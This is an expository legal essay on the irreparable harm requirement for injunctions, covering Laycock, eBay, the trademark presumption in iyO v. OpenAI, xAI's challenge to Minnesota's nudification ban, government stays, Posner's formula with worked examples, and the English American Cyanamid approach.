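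Laycock argues that when courts refuse injunctions, they do so for reasons other than the adequacy of damages. Tearing down a wall that stands two inches over a boundary might cost the defendant far more than the strip of land is worth to his neighbour. Other orders would require a judge to supervise a building project for years, force an employee to work for someone he has left, or stop a newspaper from publishing. Laycock wants judges to give these reasons openly. If a judge says only that damages are adequate, nobody can tell whether she was really worried about the cost to the defendant, or argue with her about it.

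*Sampson v. Murray* fits his account fairly well, since Rehnquist's fear of making injunctions routine in employment cases explains the result better than the idea that back pay makes up for being fired.

Laycock's survey is strong evidence that the rule rarely keeps plaintiffs who win in court from getting an injunction. It is weaker evidence that the rule has no effect, because lawyers know the rule and advise their clients accordingly. If a buyer's lawyer expects a judge to refuse to order delivery of standard steel, she will sue for damages, and no reported case will show that the rule changed her decision.

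The thesis also applies mainly to permanent injunctions. Laycock thinks the requirement is real and more demanding when a plaintiff seeks relief before trial. Once a plaintiff has proved his right, there is little reason to make him take money instead of the right itself. Before trial the right is uncertain, so the judge has reason to let the plaintiff bear any loss that a final judgment could still repair.

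The cases in the previous section support Laycock on this point. Judge Lee refused the music publishers' injunction and Judge Boasberg refused to delay the union reporting rule, both for lack of irreparable harm. Lee was also troubled by how many songs the order might cover, which is the kind of practical reason Laycock has in mind. Even so, better evidence of harm would have forced her to consider the remaining factors.

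### The Supreme Court's revival of the requirement

Many scholars agreed with Laycock that the separation between damages and equitable remedies, such as injunctions, was disappearing and should disappear, but the Supreme Court reinforced it. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (Bray, 2015) counted eleven cases, in nearly as many areas of law, that together "deeply entrenched" the requirement that a plaintiff have no adequate remedy at law. The cases were decided over about fifteen years and include *Winter*, *Nken* and *Grupo Mexicano*.

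According to Bray, the Court never explained why the old division was worth keeping and appealed to tradition instead. He counted fourteen uses of "tradition" or related words in one eight-page decision. He thinks the history is artificial, because it smooths over centuries in which equity courts did different things, and in places wrong. He still defends the project on the whole, because many statutes authorise "equitable relief", so judges have to give the phrase some meaning, and a tidied version of the past is easier to apply than the real one. He also finds that the Court's appeals to tradition sometimes expanded the available remedies.

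Bray's cases show that judges must now take the requirement seriously in their written opinions. Laycock knew that judges recited the rule, but he claimed that it had no influence on their decisions, so these cases do not directly refute him. Refuting him would require showing that results changed when the Court insisted on the requirement. Patent law is the best place to look, because the Court changed the rule there on a known date.

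#### eBay v. MercExchange

The Supreme Court relied heavily on tradition in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a method of running an online market, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused a permanent injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them itself. The Federal Circuit reversed, applying its general rule that a patent holder who won at trial received an injunction unless the circumstances were exceptional.

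Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected both approaches. A judge could not assume that infringement calls for an injunction, or that an owner who only licenses patents never deserves one. The patent holder must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that remedies such as damages cannot adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

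The justices agreed on this test but differed on how courts should apply it. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two others, wrote that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since the early nineteenth century, and that this history should still guide them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three others, wrote that companies that buy patents mainly to collect fees could use the threat of an injunction to extract an exorbitant payment, and that damages might well be enough in such cases.

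Lower courts then began to abandon presumptions of irreparable harm. The Second Circuit did so for copyright in 2010, in J. D. Salinger's suit against an unauthorised sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the Federal Circuit followed for patents in 2011. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically modified alfalfa, the Supreme Court also rejected the idea that a violation of the National Environmental Policy Act normally entitles the plaintiff to an injunction.

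#### Is the eBay test coherent?

Boudreaux argues in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (2025) that the Supreme Court confused the preliminary injunction, a procedural device, with the permanent injunction, a remedy for a proven violation. The traditional question for a permanent injunction was whether money could repair the injury. In *eBay*, the Court made that question the second factor of its test and added irreparable injury as a separate requirement under the first.

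It is hard to see what the addition requires. A plaintiff satisfies both factors if money cannot repair the injury and fails both if it can. Boudreaux observes that some judges have given the first factor a separate meaning by reading "irreparable" as "significant". They have made the size of the harm part of the definition, much as the District of Columbia Circuit did in *Wisconsin Gas*.

The confusion has practical effects in environmental law, where plaintiffs usually want the violation to stop and have little use for damages. Under *eBay*, a judge may find that a factory is breaking its pollution permit and still allow it to continue. Boudreaux contrasts this with *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), in which the Supreme Court stopped a dam expected to wipe out the only known population of the snail darter, a small fish. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had already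 given endangered species the highest priority, so judges should not weigh the priorities again.

Boudreaux would prefer courts to follow the words of the statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act, for example, directs them to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Failing that, he wants courts to presume that proof of a continuing violation warrants an injunction, with narrow exceptions for compelling national interests.

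Boudreaux's criticism of the duplicated factor is convincing. His presumption would work well for a factory that keeps exceeding its limits, but it is less attractive for a violation that causes no harm. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had dropped bombs in the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the required discharge permit. The trial judge found no harm to water quality. He ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court held that he could. Boudreaux's exception for national interests might cover the Navy, but it would not cover a marina that had neglected to renew a permit it was sure to receive, even though closing the marina would not improve the water quality.

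### What happened to outcomes

*eBay* appears to have changed results in patent cases. Before 2006, a patent holder who won at trial nearly always obtained a permanent injunction. In a 2016 study in the *Iowa Law Review*, Christopher Seaman examined 218 contested decisions from the seven and a half years after *eBay*. Trial courts granted the injunction in 72.5 per cent of them. Companies whose main business was licensing and enforcing patents succeeded in only 16 per cent of their cases, and all other patent holders in about 80 per cent.

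Judges applying the test sincerely would produce this pattern, because a company that earns its money from licence fees has lost a fee, which the defendant can pay later, while a manufacturer whose rival has copied its product may lose customers and market position. But judges would also produce it if they shared Kennedy's dislike of companies that use patents for leverage and wrote about irreparable harm because the test required it. The figures are evidence against the claim that the requirement makes no difference to who wins, at least in this field, but they don't show why a particular judge ruled as she did.

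In environmental cases, the effect of a stricter test is harder to see. Sibley and Caulder (2017), in *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions in Challenges Under Environmental Protection Laws*, write that before *Winter* federal judges were increasingly tempted to halt pipelines, mines and highways for a few months, even when they were not sure the plaintiff would succeed. *Winter* seemed likely to make the test stricter and more certain, but in their account the appeals courts interpreted it in ways that produced further disagreement. Both practised in the energy and environmental litigation group of a large law firm, and they clearly regard the stricter test as an improvement. The split over the sliding scale supports their complaint about uncertainty, whether or not a stricter test is better.

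Even if everyone agreed on how to count, a grant rate would not show whether the test decides cases. Suppose plaintiffs bring 100 motions a year under a lenient test and win 40. The test becomes stricter, lawyers stop bringing their weakest cases, and the next year plaintiffs win 30 of 60 motions. The success rate has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, although the test is harder to meet and judges have granted ten fewer injunctions. The same caution applies to Seaman's figures, since some patent holders who expected to lose after 2006 presumably settled or never sought an injunction.

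### Trademarks and the presumption Congress restored

A trademark is a name or sign that identifies who makes a product. Courts used to presume irreparable harm when one business had probably infringed another's mark. They reasoned that a customer who buys a bad product under a confusingly similar name may avoid the real one for years and never tell anybody why, so the owner cannot trace the loss. After *eBay*, several courts dropped the presumption. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit overturned an injunction over the name of the singing group The Platters because there was no evidence that the plaintiff was likely to suffer irreparable harm.

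Congress reversed this trend in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020. A plaintiff who shows that he will probably win on the merits now gets a rebuttable presumption of irreparable harm, which means the judge assumes the harm unless the defendant gives her sufficient reason not to. The presumption applies to preliminary injunctions and to temporary restraining orders, which are short emergency orders.

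The presumption helped iyO, a small company, in a dispute with OpenAI over the name of an AI device. iyO was developing a computer worn in the ear. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a venture with the designer Jony Ive to make AI hardware under the name "io", which sounds the same as "iyO". iyO sued in June and obtained a temporary restraining order against the use of the name. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the order that December, citing both the statutory presumption and sworn statements that supported the finding of harm.

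iyO then asked for a preliminary injunction. By that time OpenAI had decided not to use "io" for its hardware. It also argued that iyO had handed over no documents about its investors or finances, so there was no proof that the name had cost iyO anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2026), granted the injunction on 23 April 2026.

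Judge Trina Thompson was not satisfied that OpenAI had given up the name "io" for good. OpenAI had stopped using it only after iyO sued. iyO had also found eight trademark applications for similar marks by another company, Weynorth Limited, and the defendants had not explained whether they were connected with it. A defendant who claims that a case is over because it has stopped the disputed conduct must make it "absolutely clear" that it will not start again, and Thompson found that an executive's sworn statement did not meet this standard.

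She dealt with irreparable harm in about a page. The parties would continue exchanging evidence until December 2026, and iyO had promised documents showing why investors had turned it down, so she could not rule out continuing harm. She added that iyO was entitled to the presumption because it would probably win on the merits.

The ruling is understandable, but it combines two questions that have different burdens of proof. OpenAI had to show that the dispute was over, whereas under *Winter* a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that harm is likely before trial. A "reasonable possibility" that the defendant will resume using a name is not obviously a likelihood, and the presumption filled that gap. The presumption was also hard for OpenAI to rebut, because the best evidence about iyO's investors was in iyO's files, and until iyO produced them, the presumption was close to conclusive.

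The injunction burdened OpenAI very little if the company meant what it said about the name, and Thompson relied on this point when she weighed the hardships. It is a good argument for the order, but it doesn't bear on whether iyO's harm was irreparable, because it would be just as good if iyO's loss were easy to repay.

The presumption does not help every trademark owner. A month later, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to stop a business from calling itself the Minnesota Monsters, despite a "strong showing" that the name infringed the plaintiff's mark, Duluth Harbor Monsters. The blog post *plaintiff delay affects irreparable harm and balance of equities* (2026) reports that the judge relied on the plaintiff's delay and did not mention the statutory presumption.

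### Constitutional rights

Courts created the presumption of irreparable harm for constitutional rights, and they usually trace it to *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). A newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, had dismissed or threatened to dismiss Republican employees because they lacked his party's support. Justice William Brennan wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms, which include speech and political association, "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury". He was announcing the Court's judgment, but only three of the nine justices, including him, fully joined the opinion.

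Two years earlier, Jeanne Murray had failed to show irreparable harm from losing a government job. The sheriff's employees faced the same loss of wages, but they were also under pressure to give up their political allegiance, and back pay would not make up for months in which someone had kept quiet to keep his job. A majority of the Supreme Court has since repeated Brennan's statement, including in a 2020 case about limits on attendance at religious services during the pandemic. Most federal appeals courts go further and presume irreparable harm from constitutional violations in general.

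DiSarro, in *A Farewell to Harms*, wants courts to abandon this presumption. He argues that a plaintiff can prove obvious harm in a few minutes, so presuming it saves hardly any time. He suspects that judges rely on the presumption because a closer look would reveal how many violations do little or no damage. Courts already accept this in suits for damages, where a plaintiff whose rights an official violated, but who cannot prove a loss, often receives a nominal sum such as $1. He sees no reason for courts to presume irreparable harm when they do not presume damages.

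DiSarro also objects to how the presumption affects constitutional law. The presumption removes what is usually the hardest part of the plaintiff's case, so more plaintiffs seek early injunctions, and judges have to give tentative answers to important questions after hurried hearings. Since more than 95 per cent of such suits end before trial, the tentative answer is often the last one. He would have plaintiffs who cannot prove irreparable harm seek a declaratory judgment instead, in which a court states that a law or practice is unconstitutional without ordering anyone to do anything.

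The comparison with damages seems to weaken DiSarro's argument in speech cases. If officials stop a woman from handing out leaflets in the week before an election, a later award of $1 does not restore her chance to persuade voters. The small award shows that money is a poor remedy, which is why the harm is called irreparable. A declaratory judgment a year later would not help her either. His argument is stronger for violations that may have changed nothing. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools had suspended pupils without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that if the schools would have suspended them anyway, and the pupils could prove no other injury, they should receive only $1. Presuming that every such error causes irreparable harm seems excessive.

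#### Plaintiffs who wait

Even a plaintiff who invokes *Elrod* may lose if he sues late. The leading recent example is the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026). In May 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread deep fakes, meaning realistic fabricated recordings or images, within 90 days before an election in order to influence it. Mary Franson, a state legislator, shared an AI-generated video of Vice President Kamala Harris without saying it was a parody. In October 2024 she asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law.

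The trial judge refused the injunction because Franson had waited more than sixteen months, and the Eighth Circuit agreed. Franson replied that Minnesota had amended the law in 2024, but the amendments changed only the penalties and the periods in which it applied. She had known about the ban from the beginning because she had voted for it. Chief Judge Steven Colloton acknowledged Brennan's statement about minimal periods of time, but observed that *Elrod* did not involve delay. He cited *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required reasonable diligence from voters challenging an electoral district on First Amendment grounds.

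A much shorter delay counted against Elon Musk's xAI a few months later. On 7 May 2026 Minnesota enacted a ban on AI products that generate "nudified" images, to take effect on 1 August. People had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of women and children. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused the order on 31 July in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, because such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

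Frank also refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that xAI would have acted faster if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, given the damage nudified images do. xAI plans to appeal (Outlook Business, *Elon Musk's xAI Fails to Halt Minnesota Law*).

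Mike Masnick's *Judge* (Techdirt, 2026) criticises the ruling. He has no sympathy for xAI, but he thinks the statute is badly drafted and probably unconstitutional. For instance, it applies even if the person pictured does not object, so Grok might break the law by showing a woman in a bikini at her own request. He thinks Frank focused on the date of the lawsuit and ignored these problems.

Delay can be evidence against irreparable harm. A company that watches a rival sell a copied product for a year without complaint probably isn't losing much, and the company knows its own losses better than the judge does. This inference is weaker for speech. If the ban is unconstitutional, every week of enforcement suppresses lawful images, and xAI's filing in July instead of May doesn't make that loss easier to repair. Ticong (2026) points out in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*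 that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling, so the law was already having an effect.

A better reason to penalise xAI's 81-day wait is that it created the need for an emergency order. If xAI had sued in May, the judge could have heard both sides and ruled before August. A plaintiff should not benefit from a rush it created. But this is a reason of fairness, so it belongs in the balance of equities, where a judge can weigh it against the seriousness of the violation. Treating the delay as proof that the harm is reparable makes the ruling look like a finding of fact about xAI's losses.

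The Minnesota Attorney General's Office also argued that xAI had alleged only financial harm, and that financial harm is not irreparable. But financial harm can be irreparable when the money can't be recovered. States, like the federal government, are usually immune from damages in federal court, so xAI might never recover money it lost by obeying an invalid law. The state's further argument, that the losses were small and unproven, was stronger.

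Minnesota lost one such case in August 2026. The same appeals court that had ruled against Franson disagreed with a trial judge who had refused a preliminary injunction to people who wanted to say that certain felons cannot vote. Stras (2026), writing for the panel, rejected the judge's view that the state could make their speech a crime.

### When the government is the one harmed

Governments have their own presumption of irreparable harm, which they rely on when they seek a stay under *Nken*. Yaradi traces it to a remark by Rehnquist in 1977. A lower court had stopped California from enforcing a law that restricted where car makers could open new dealerships. Rehnquist, acting alone on an emergency request, gave practical reasons for a stay, such as the difficulty of removing a dealership once it had opened. He added that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops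 it from carrying out statutes passed by the people's representatives.

Courts largely ignored the remark until 2012, when Roberts quoted it in *Maryland v. King*. A Maryland court had struck down a law that let the police collect DNA from people charged with serious crimes. Roberts, also acting alone, granted a stay. He relied on the insult to the legislature, but he also thought the state would lose evidence it needed to solve violent crimes.

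Defenders of the presumption argue that voters choose the legislature, so if a single judge wrongly blocks its statute for two years, the public goes without a law it was entitled to have. No later judgment can restore those two years, and nobody will pay damages for them. The law professor Jonathan Adler makes a similar argument for presidents, who have limited time to carry out the policies they were elected on. Opponents who lose every case on the merits could still defeat a policy by keeping it in court until the president leaves office.

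This point is correct on the plain definition of irreparable harm, but it applies to every party to a lawsuit, since each loses time that no court can return. A couple kept apart for two years by an unlawful visa rule loses that time as surely as the government does when a judge blocks a lawful rule. If lost time is enough, both sides will always face irreparable harm, and the presumption doesn't help a court decide whose is worse.

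#### From statutes to executive orders

The Supreme Court has extended the idea from statutes to decisions by the president. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned an executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States. Several trial judges had issued universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying the order to anyone, including people who had not sued. The Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It found that the government was likely to suffer irreparable harm because such an injunction improperly intrudes on another branch and stops it from applying its policies to people outside the case.

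That reasoning concerns the excessive breadth of the injunctions, and Yaradi argues that it should go no further. But later in 2025 the Court or individual justices relied on *CASA* or *King* in cases with narrower orders, including one about immigration stops in the Los Angeles area. In another, *Trump v. Orr*, the trial judge had protected a defined class of people from a policy requiring passports to show the holder's sex at birth. The Supreme Court suspended the order and found irreparable injury to the government, without weighing the anxiety and risk of violence that the trial judge had found the passport holders would face. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that an executive order is not a statute, so blocking it does not thwart the people's elected representatives in the same way.

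Jackson's distinction is persuasive, since a president can issue an executive order quickly and without a legislative vote. But many orders carry out powers that Congress gave the president by statute, which blurs the distinction. Justice Kavanaugh defended the immigration stops as an exercise of such powers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the statute permitted such stops but did not require the particular practices that the judge had forbidden. Her answer seems right, because a government with several lawful ways to enforce a statute can still enforce it while a court blocks one of them.

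If courts always presume harm to the government, the second *Nken* factor is the same in every case and cannot affect the result. Yaradi finds that the Court often says little about the other side's harm or the public interest either, so the merits decide the case. Some judges reason instead that a government suffers no harm from an order to stop acting unlawfully, but this also makes harm depend on who is right about the law. Laycock's complaint that judges recite one factor while something else decides the case applies here too.

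Yaradi reports that the Court decided 25 emergency applications about the Trump administration's actions in 2025 and ruled for the administration in 20, or 80 per cent. The Biden administration made 17 applications in four years and won 53 per cent. Yaradi acknowledges Adler's reply that the Trump administration chose its cases carefully. This is plausible, since by the end of March 2026 it had filed 32 applications, while one tracker listed 233 active lawsuits against its policies. As with the patent and environmental figures, the success rate depends on which cases people bring. The opinions are better evidence for Yaradi's criticism than the percentages, because in them the justices presume harm where earlier cases would have required proof.

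In *Equitable Regulatory Balancing*, Nachmany (2026) argues that courts should stop treating the government's interest as identical in every case. He complains that courts reviewing regulations call the interests on both sides "very weighty" and then decide on the merits. He wants judges to give the government's interest less weight when a regulation is novel, and to pay more attention to the role of the states. He also wants them to respect the president's interest in managing his own branch and to consider how broad the requested order is.

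The last of these principles follows most naturally from the idea of harm. An order that exempts one factory from a rule still lets the government apply it to thousands of others, but an order against the whole rule does not. The novelty principle is more debatable. A new rule may be easier to postpone because people have managed without it, but a government facing a new disease or technology has to act through new rules. Judges may also treat novelty as a sign that the rule is unlawful, which would bring the merits back into the assessment of harm.

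#### A refusal in December 2025

The Court showed in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* that the presumption has some limit. On 19 December 2025 it refused the government a stay, with no recorded dissent, because the government "has not demonstrated that it will suffer irreparable harm". Baude (2025), in *Margolin and Irreparable Harm*, welcomed that sentence as a possible return to assessing such harm more precisely. He also warned against reading much into the sentence, since the Court left the government free to apply again if the trial judge began ordering it to disclose evidence.

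His caution is justified. The immigration judges' association was challenging limits on its members' public speaking, and the appeals court had sent the case back to a trial judge to find more facts. No court had blocked the policy, so the government faced only the burden of continuing to litigate. The Court could find that this burden was not enough and still accept that an injunction against a policy causes irreparable harm.

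Four days later the administration lost again, in *Trump v. Illinois*, when the Court refused to let it deploy the National Guard around Chicago. A judge had blocked a presidential decision, so the presumption of irreparable harm would have applied in full, and the Court did not question that presumption. The government lost because it had not identified a source of legal authority for the deployment.

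## Weighing irreparable harm on both sides

An injunction can do irreparable harm to the person it restrains. Suppose a judge orders a small brewery to stop selling its main beer because a rival claims to own the recipe. The brewery wins at trial eighteen months later, but by then it has lost its customers and dismissed its staff, and the bond the rival posted covers only part of the loss. A judge who considered only the rival's possible losses would have overlooked this harm to the brewery.

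*Winter* puts the defendant's hardship in the third factor but gives judges no method for weighing it. The law professor John Leubsdorf had proposed one in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978. He thought a judge should multiply the size of each possible irreparable loss by its probability and choose the order that minimises the expected loss. He would count only "irreparable harm to legal rights", as Brooks quotes him in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies*. A company that is infringing a patent has no right to its infringing sales, so losing them to an injunction would not count. The judge needs probabilities because she does not know before trial whose rights are at stake.

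### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner turned this idea into an inequality in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986). Hospital Products, a small manufacturer in financial trouble, made surgical staplers. American Hospital Supply, the world's largest distributor of medical supplies, had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States. Its contract renewed automatically unless it gave notice by 3 June 1985. The distributor confirmed the renewal that day, but the next day Hospital Products announced that it would treat the contract as over. A trial judge issued an injunction requiring Hospital Products to honor the contract until trial, and two months later the company filed for bankruptcy. The appeals court upheld the injunction.

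Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge compares the expected harm from refusing with the expected harm from granting. If third parties, such as hospitals that need the staplers, would also suffer, she adds their harm to Hp or Hd.

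Posner called the formula a counterpart to Judge Learned Hand's rule for negligence, under which someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the loss from an accident multiplied by the accident's probability. Brooks reports that scholars offer hardly any alternatives to the approach and that Massachusetts has expressly adopted it.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Without an injunction he would lose $5 million before trial, but he would later recover $4 million of it in damages, so Hp is $1 million. The injunction would cost the defendant $2 million.

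| What the judge counts | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she grants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreparable losses, no bond | 0.6 × $1m = $0.6m | 0.4 × $2m = $0.8m | Refuse |
| Irreparable losses, $1m bond | 0.6 × $1m = $0.6m | 0.4 × $1m = $0.4m | Grant |
| The plaintiff's whole loss, no bond | 0.6 × $5m = $3m | 0.4 × $2m = $0.8m | Grant, by mistake |

In the last row the judge has mistakenly counted $4 million that the plaintiff would get back anyway. If there is no bond, the plaintiff needs a better than 67 per cent chance of winning when the judge counts correctly, but only a better than 29 per cent chance when she counts his whole loss.

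The formula can also favour a plaintiff who will probably lose. If he has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, but stands to lose $10 million irreparably and the defendant only $1 million, the judge compares $2 million (20 per cent of $10 million) with $0.8 million (80 per cent of $1 million). Since *Winter*, however, most federal judges can use the formula only if the plaintiff is likely both to succeed and to suffer irreparable harm. They would have to refuse this plaintiff, and also one who faces a 5 per cent risk of losing $200 million, although his expected loss is also $10 million.

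### What a bond changes

The $1 million bond reverses the result in the example because it makes half of the defendant's loss recoverable. Any bond above $500,000 would also reverse it. A bond also makes the plaintiff consider the strength of his case. With a $1 million bond, he expects to pay out $400,000 on average, and the order saves him an expected $600,000. With a $2 million bond, he would expect to pay $800,000, so he would do better to withdraw his request unless he had something else to gain from the order. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, mentions that judges could use bonds to find out what each side privately expects to lose.

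A defendant in federal court can usually recover no more than the amount of the bond, so a judge who sets it too low leaves the defendant to bear most of the loss. In a 2019 case, a trial judge stopped several franchisees from running a rival business and set the bond at $10,000. The Seventh Circuit told the judge to reconsider the amount because it did not approximate the franchisees' predictable losses, according to a bar association's summary (ISBA, *Auto Driveaway Franchise Systems, LLC v. Auto Driveaway Richmond LLC*, 2019).

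*The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* reports a Federal Circuit ruling of 1 July 2026 on a missing bond. A trial judge had stopped the drug company Hetero from launching a generic version of Otsuka's neurological drug Nuedexta. He required no bond from Otsuka, calling Hetero's risk of financial harm "speculative at best". The Federal Circuit rejected that part of the order. This seems right, because patent holders regularly obtain injunctions by arguing that their lost sales would be impossible to calculate. A judge who accepts that argument can hardly disregard the defendant's lost sales because they are uncertain.

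A bond requirement can also stop plaintiffs with good claims but little money from getting an injunction. Habitat, a non-profit group, obtained an injunction against the US Forest Service, later lost the case, and argued that a non-profit should not have had to post a bond. Posner rejected the argument, and the group faced damages of up to $10,000, the amount of its bond (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2010). This fits his formula, because a plaintiff's good intentions do not reduce the defendant's loss. A judge could still set a low bond for a poor plaintiff, but she would then have to count the uncovered loss in Hd.

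The same is true if the parties have agreed to do without a bond. Wisconsin Law Journal (2011) reports a dispute over a contract that allowed the drug company Roche to block the sale of a business, MAS, while an arbitrator heard the case. The contract also waived the bond, so MAS could not claim compensation if its $43 million sale to another company fell through. The judges wrote that a court should still consider that risk, perhaps by limiting the injunction's length. They also asked whether Roche would pay MAS's investors for the delay, since $43 million in January is worth more than the same sum a year later.

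Even full compensation may leave a loss that the formula omits. Brooks describes a 2008 manuscript in which Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina point out that a payment often only changes who bears a loss. If an injunction keeps a factory idle, the bond can repay its owner, but nobody gets the goods it would have made. Grosskopf and Medina would count such a loss in full, whether or not anyone pays for it later. If the plaintiff in the example would lose his $5 million by having to close a plant, they would count all of it, and the judge in the last row of the table would be right after all. If he would lose it because customers moved to the defendant, most of it might not count.

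Grosskopf and Medina are correct about waste, and their argument resembles Sidak's distinction between destroying value and transferring it. But they want judges to use the test to protect society from losses that make nobody richer, whereas its ordinary purpose is to protect the parties from losses that will go uncompensated.

### The English order of questions

English judges also consider whether money would repair each side's loss, but they take the questions in order and avoid estimating the plaintiff's chances if they can. The House of Lords set out this approach in *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd* (1975), a dispute over surgical stitches that dissolve in the body. Cyanamid had a patent on stitches made from a particular chemical chain, and by 1973 it had about 15 per cent of the British market. Ethicon, which supplied 80 per cent with stitches made from animal tissue, planned to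 launch an artificial stitch whose chain contained a second ingredient. Whether the new stitch infringed the patent depended on the meaning of three words in the patent.

The trial judge found a strong case of infringement and granted an injunction. The Court of Appeal spent eight days on the same written evidence, found no sufficient case, and lifted it. Lord Diplock thought both courts had gone wrong by trying to decide the merits on statements that nobody had tested by cross-examination. He set out these steps instead:

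1. The judge considers whether there is "a serious question to be tried", which excludes only claims with no real prospect of success.
2. If damages would adequately compensate the plaintiff, and the defendant could pay them, she should normally refuse the injunction, however strong the claim looks.
3. If they would not, she considers whether the plaintiff's promise to pay for a wrongful injunction would adequately protect the defendant. If it would, and the plaintiff could pay, the defendant's losses give her no reason to refuse.
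4. If there is doubt about whether money would be enough for either side, she weighs the "balance of convenience", which covers all the circumstances.

The promise in the third step, called an undertaking in damages, serves much the same purpose as a bond in the United States, but it covers any loss the injunction causes, without a fixed ceiling. In the worked example, an English judge would find first that damages leave the plaintiff $1 million short, and then that a solvent plaintiff could repay the defendant's whole $2 million, so she would normally grant the order. Without a bond, the American judge would refuse it on the same facts.

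The steps are still current. *Interim Injunctions Finding The Balance*, from the London barristers' chambers 8 New Square, sets them out with reference to a 2025 Court of Appeal judgment. It puts the third step more strongly, stating that the judge should normally grant the injunction if the undertaking would be adequate.

Many cases reach the last step because money would not fully compensate either side. In a 2008 dispute between the drug companies Leo and Sandoz, the trial judge found that damages would not fully compensate either company and that the uncertainty was probably worse for Sandoz, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. In Diplock's view, the extent of each side's uncompensated loss is always significant at this stage. If other factors are even, he would preserve the status quo, since delaying a new business usually does less damage than interrupting an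 established one. Ethicon's stitches were not yet on sale, so an injunction would not close any factories, and the Lords restored the injunction. The judge may consider the strength of the claim if the two sides' losses are similar and undisputed evidence shows that one case is much stronger.

The *Cyanamid* approach leaves too little room for the merits when a claim is weak but serious enough to try. Suppose the plaintiff has a 15 per cent chance of winning and would irreparably lose $3 million without an injunction, while the defendant would lose $1 million with one. Under Posner's formula the judge would refuse, because 15 per cent of $3 million ($0.45 million) is less than 85 per cent of $1 million ($0.85 million). Under *Cyanamid*, the balance of convenience would probably favour the plaintiff. Diplock's answer is that a judge cannot reliably tell 15 per cent from 50 on untested evidence,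 and the two courts' opposite readings of the same documents support him. He qualified his approach in *NWL v. Woods* (1979), saying that a judge should consider the likely outcome when an early order would in practice end the dispute.

### False precision and harms without prices

Some American critics thought Posner had used arithmetic where it did not belong. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a 1987 article, calls his efforts to "Benthamize civil procedure" an abomination. Jeremy Bentham was the philosopher who proposed judging actions by adding up pleasures and pains. The article allows econometrics a limited role in deciding what the law should be, but none in procedural motions like this one.

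Posner meant the formula to show how the traditional factors relate to each other. He had written in the opinion that he was not proposing a new legal standard or forcing judges into a "quantitative straitjacket". A judge can use the formula to relate the factors without exact figures. In the worked example, she should refuse the injunction without a bond if the plaintiff's chance is below 67 per cent, and grant it with a $1 million bond if his chance is above 50 per cent. If she can say only that his chance is between 55 and 65 per cent, she should still refuse without the bond and grant with it. Judge Heytens's doubt that judges can tell a 75 per cent chance from a 70 per cent chance matters only when the threshold falls between those two figures.

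The objection that irreparable losses are often the ones nobody can measure is harder to answer. Lichtman thinks most of them have a price, but one that courts cannot discover. He argues that a civil rights activist would often give up a demonstration on one Sunday for enough money to hold ten the following week. That may be true of a general campaign, but ten later demonstrations are no use to someone who wants to influence a vote on the Monday.

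A judge can sometimes avoid putting a dollar figure on the plaintiff's loss by calculating how large it would have to be to justify an injunction. If the plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of winning and an injunction would cost the defendant $2 million, she should grant it if the plaintiff's loss would be worse than losing about $1.3 million. She can conclude that destroying a village's burial ground is worse than that without deciding how much worse. This works only when the comparison is fairly clear, and she first has to describe the loss correctly.

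*Adams v. Vance* (1978), a whaling case that Brooks discusses, shows how a description of harm can go wrong. An international commission had banned hunting bowhead whales for a year, and the US government chose not to object. Inupiat hunters in Alaska sued, and a trial judge ordered the Secretary of State to file an objection. The District of Columbia Circuit reversed, partly because the hunters had food reserves and the government had promised help. It gave more weight to the effect on foreign relations. But food aid could replace only the food the whales provided, and the court had itself described the hunt as central to a culture thousands of years old.

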